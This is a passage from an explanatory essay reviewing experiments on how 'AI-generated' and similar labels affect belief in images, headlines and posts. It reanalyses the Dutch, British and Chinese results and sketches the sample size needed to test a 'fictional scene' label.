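The differences between the four groups weren't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that labels were ineffective overall. That conclusion is too strong. The credibility gap between no notice and "Made with AI" is about 0.13 standard deviations, almost the same as the effect of the "AI-generated" label on belief in the first American experiment. With about 255 people in each group, the 95% interval for the gap runs from roughly −0.30 to +0.04, which includes zero but also the effects from the US and Germany.

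Combining the three groups that saw a notice gives a more sensitive test. Their average credibility rating is 3.43, which is 0.29 below the control group's. If the groups were equal in size, the standard error is about 0.12, so the difference is 2.4 standard errors. This comparison was chosen after seeing the results, so it should be treated with some caution, but it suggests that the Dutch experiment found the usual small effect with too few people to confirm it for each notice.

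The effect of the notices seemed to depend on the topic. For posts about refugees, community notes clearly lowered agreement with the false claim, from 3.31 to 2.56. They also reduced the picture's credibility more among people with strong anti-immigration views and those with little trust in fact-checkers. None of the notices had a significant effect for the climate posts.

Community notes, which are written by other users, may well persuade people who regard fact-checkers as part of an establishment they distrust. However, Weikmann and colleagues tested many combinations of notice, topic and attitude, and a few would probably look significant by chance. If the notes worked by showing what many others think, people who generally trusted the judgement of crowds should have been more responsive to them, but they weren't.

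### Labels that readers don't notice or remember

Some participants in the American experiments admitted that they hadn't seen the label at first. A British experiment shows how large this problem may be. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) had 2,870 UK adults read the same real article about protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a closely matched picture from OpenAI's DALL·E. For half of the readers in each group, a line under the picture credited the photographer or identified the picture as AI-generated. Readers spent over 90 seconds on the page on average. Later in the survey, they had to answer a yes-or-no question about whether the picture was AI-generated.

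| Picture | Said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph with credit | 42.9% |
| AI picture, no label | 45.8% |
| AI picture with label | 51.6% |

Nearly half the people who had seen the label said that the picture wasn't AI-generated. Suppose a share n of readers noticed and remembered the label, and everyone else answered like the people who saw none. Then

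n + (1 − n) × 45.8% = 51.6%

so n is only about 11%. The same calculation for the photographer's credit gives about 9%. Some of the others may have read the line and forgotten it, or not believed it, but for most readers it might as well not have been there.

This helps to explain why labels hardly affected what readers did next. In each group, between 36.5% and 39.3% of readers asked for the publisher's newsletter, and the differences between groups could be due to chance. Readers who thought the picture was AI-generated asked for the newsletter less often and rated the publisher lower, and it made little difference whether they were right about the picture.

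Adena and colleagues conclude that belief drives behaviour, but they didn't assign these beliefs at random. Someone who already distrusts the publisher may be quicker to suspect its pictures, so distrust could cause the belief. The study did assign the pictures at random, and readers who saw the labelled AI picture rated the publisher's quality lower on average than readers who saw the credited photograph. This is better evidence that disclosure hurts the publisher, and it gives publishers a reason to prefer an inconspicuous label.

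The label also affected how some readers saw the text. One participant concluded from the caption that the whole article was AI-generated. According to Adena and colleagues, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found a similar reaction to headlines. People trusted headlines labeled "AI-generated" less, even when the headlines were accurate or written by a person. Many seem to have assumed that AI had produced the entire story.

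### Labels on text

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang report a Chinese experiment in which 433 people rated the credibility of eight posts on food safety and disease prevention. GPT-4 wrote the posts in the style of the social network Weibo. Half were accurate and half repeated known health rumours. Each was shown with or without a red notice that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". The notice lowered the credibility of accurate posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale but raised the credibility of false ones.

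Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which makes a false claim that sounds factual more believable, but also as cold, which makes an explanation that needs a human expert less believable. They add that Chinese audiences tend to view AI more favourably than Western ones. The food safety answers offer some support for this, since the notice helped false posts less among people with negative attitudes towards AI. The disease posts showed no such pattern.

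A simpler explanation may be that the notice made readers less sure of their own judgement, so they moved all their ratings towards the middle of the scale. The researchers had chosen accurate posts that scored above 3.5 in a pilot test and false ones that scored between 1.5 and 2.5, so this shift would lower the ratings of the accurate posts and raise those of the false ones. A trial with convincing falsehoods and implausible truths could distinguish between the two explanations. The study used only four posts of each kind, so the result also needs repeating before anyone treats it as a general rule.

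The effect of labels may be different again for political arguments. According to Pawelczyk and colleagues, *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos et al., 2025) found that AI-generated messages did not necessarily become less persuasive even when participants correctly recognised their source.

This result is compatible with the drop in trust in headlines, because the two studies measured different things. A reader who sees the headline "Soldiers fire on strikers" has little besides the source to judge it by, so doubts about the source directly affect belief in the claim. An argument for a shorter working week contains reasons that the reader can weigh without trusting whoever wrote them. Invented detail in factual-style prose is more like the headline in this respect. The label should therefore reduce belief in Rosa Bianchi's quotation in a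 supposed news report more than it reduces agreement with an opinion column about the strike, but none of these experiments tested that comparison.

### What a test of a "fiction" label would need

The studies described here tested fact-checks, notices about AI, and warnings that a post was altered or misleading. None tested a label such as "fictional scene" or "reconstruction".

A useful experiment could show people who have never heard of the Lawrence strike a generated picture of the march, with a documented detail (women among the strikers) and an invented one (the banner's slogan). Different groups would see no label, "AI-generated", "fictional scene", or a specific label such as "Women took part in the strike, but the slogan is invented". The main measure would be

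D = belief in the documented detail − belief in the invented detail

Suppose 70% of people who see no label believe the first detail and 60% believe the second. If the label "AI-generated" lowers these figures to 55% and 45%, the gap between them, D, is still 10 points, so the label has made people more doubtful without helping them tell the two details apart. The specific label has a good chance of raising D, since in experiments with historical films, correcting a particular error worked and a general warning didn't. "Fictional scene" might fail differently if viewers dismiss the woman holding the banner as invented but still assume that the slogan is real background.

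The experiment would also need real archive photographs without labels, to check whether labels on other images change people's trust in the real ones. Researchers should ask participants whether they noticed the label, and show some of them a copy with the label cropped out.

It would have to be large. If each person sees one picture, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations is about

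n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

An experiment needs 392 people per group to detect an effect of d = 0.2, but 1,568 per group to detect d = 0.1, a plausible difference between two label wordings. Four groups would then need almost 6,300 people. A second test two weeks later would show whether people remember the slogan after forgetting the label. If a third of the participants didn't return for it, the researchers would have to start with more than 9,400.
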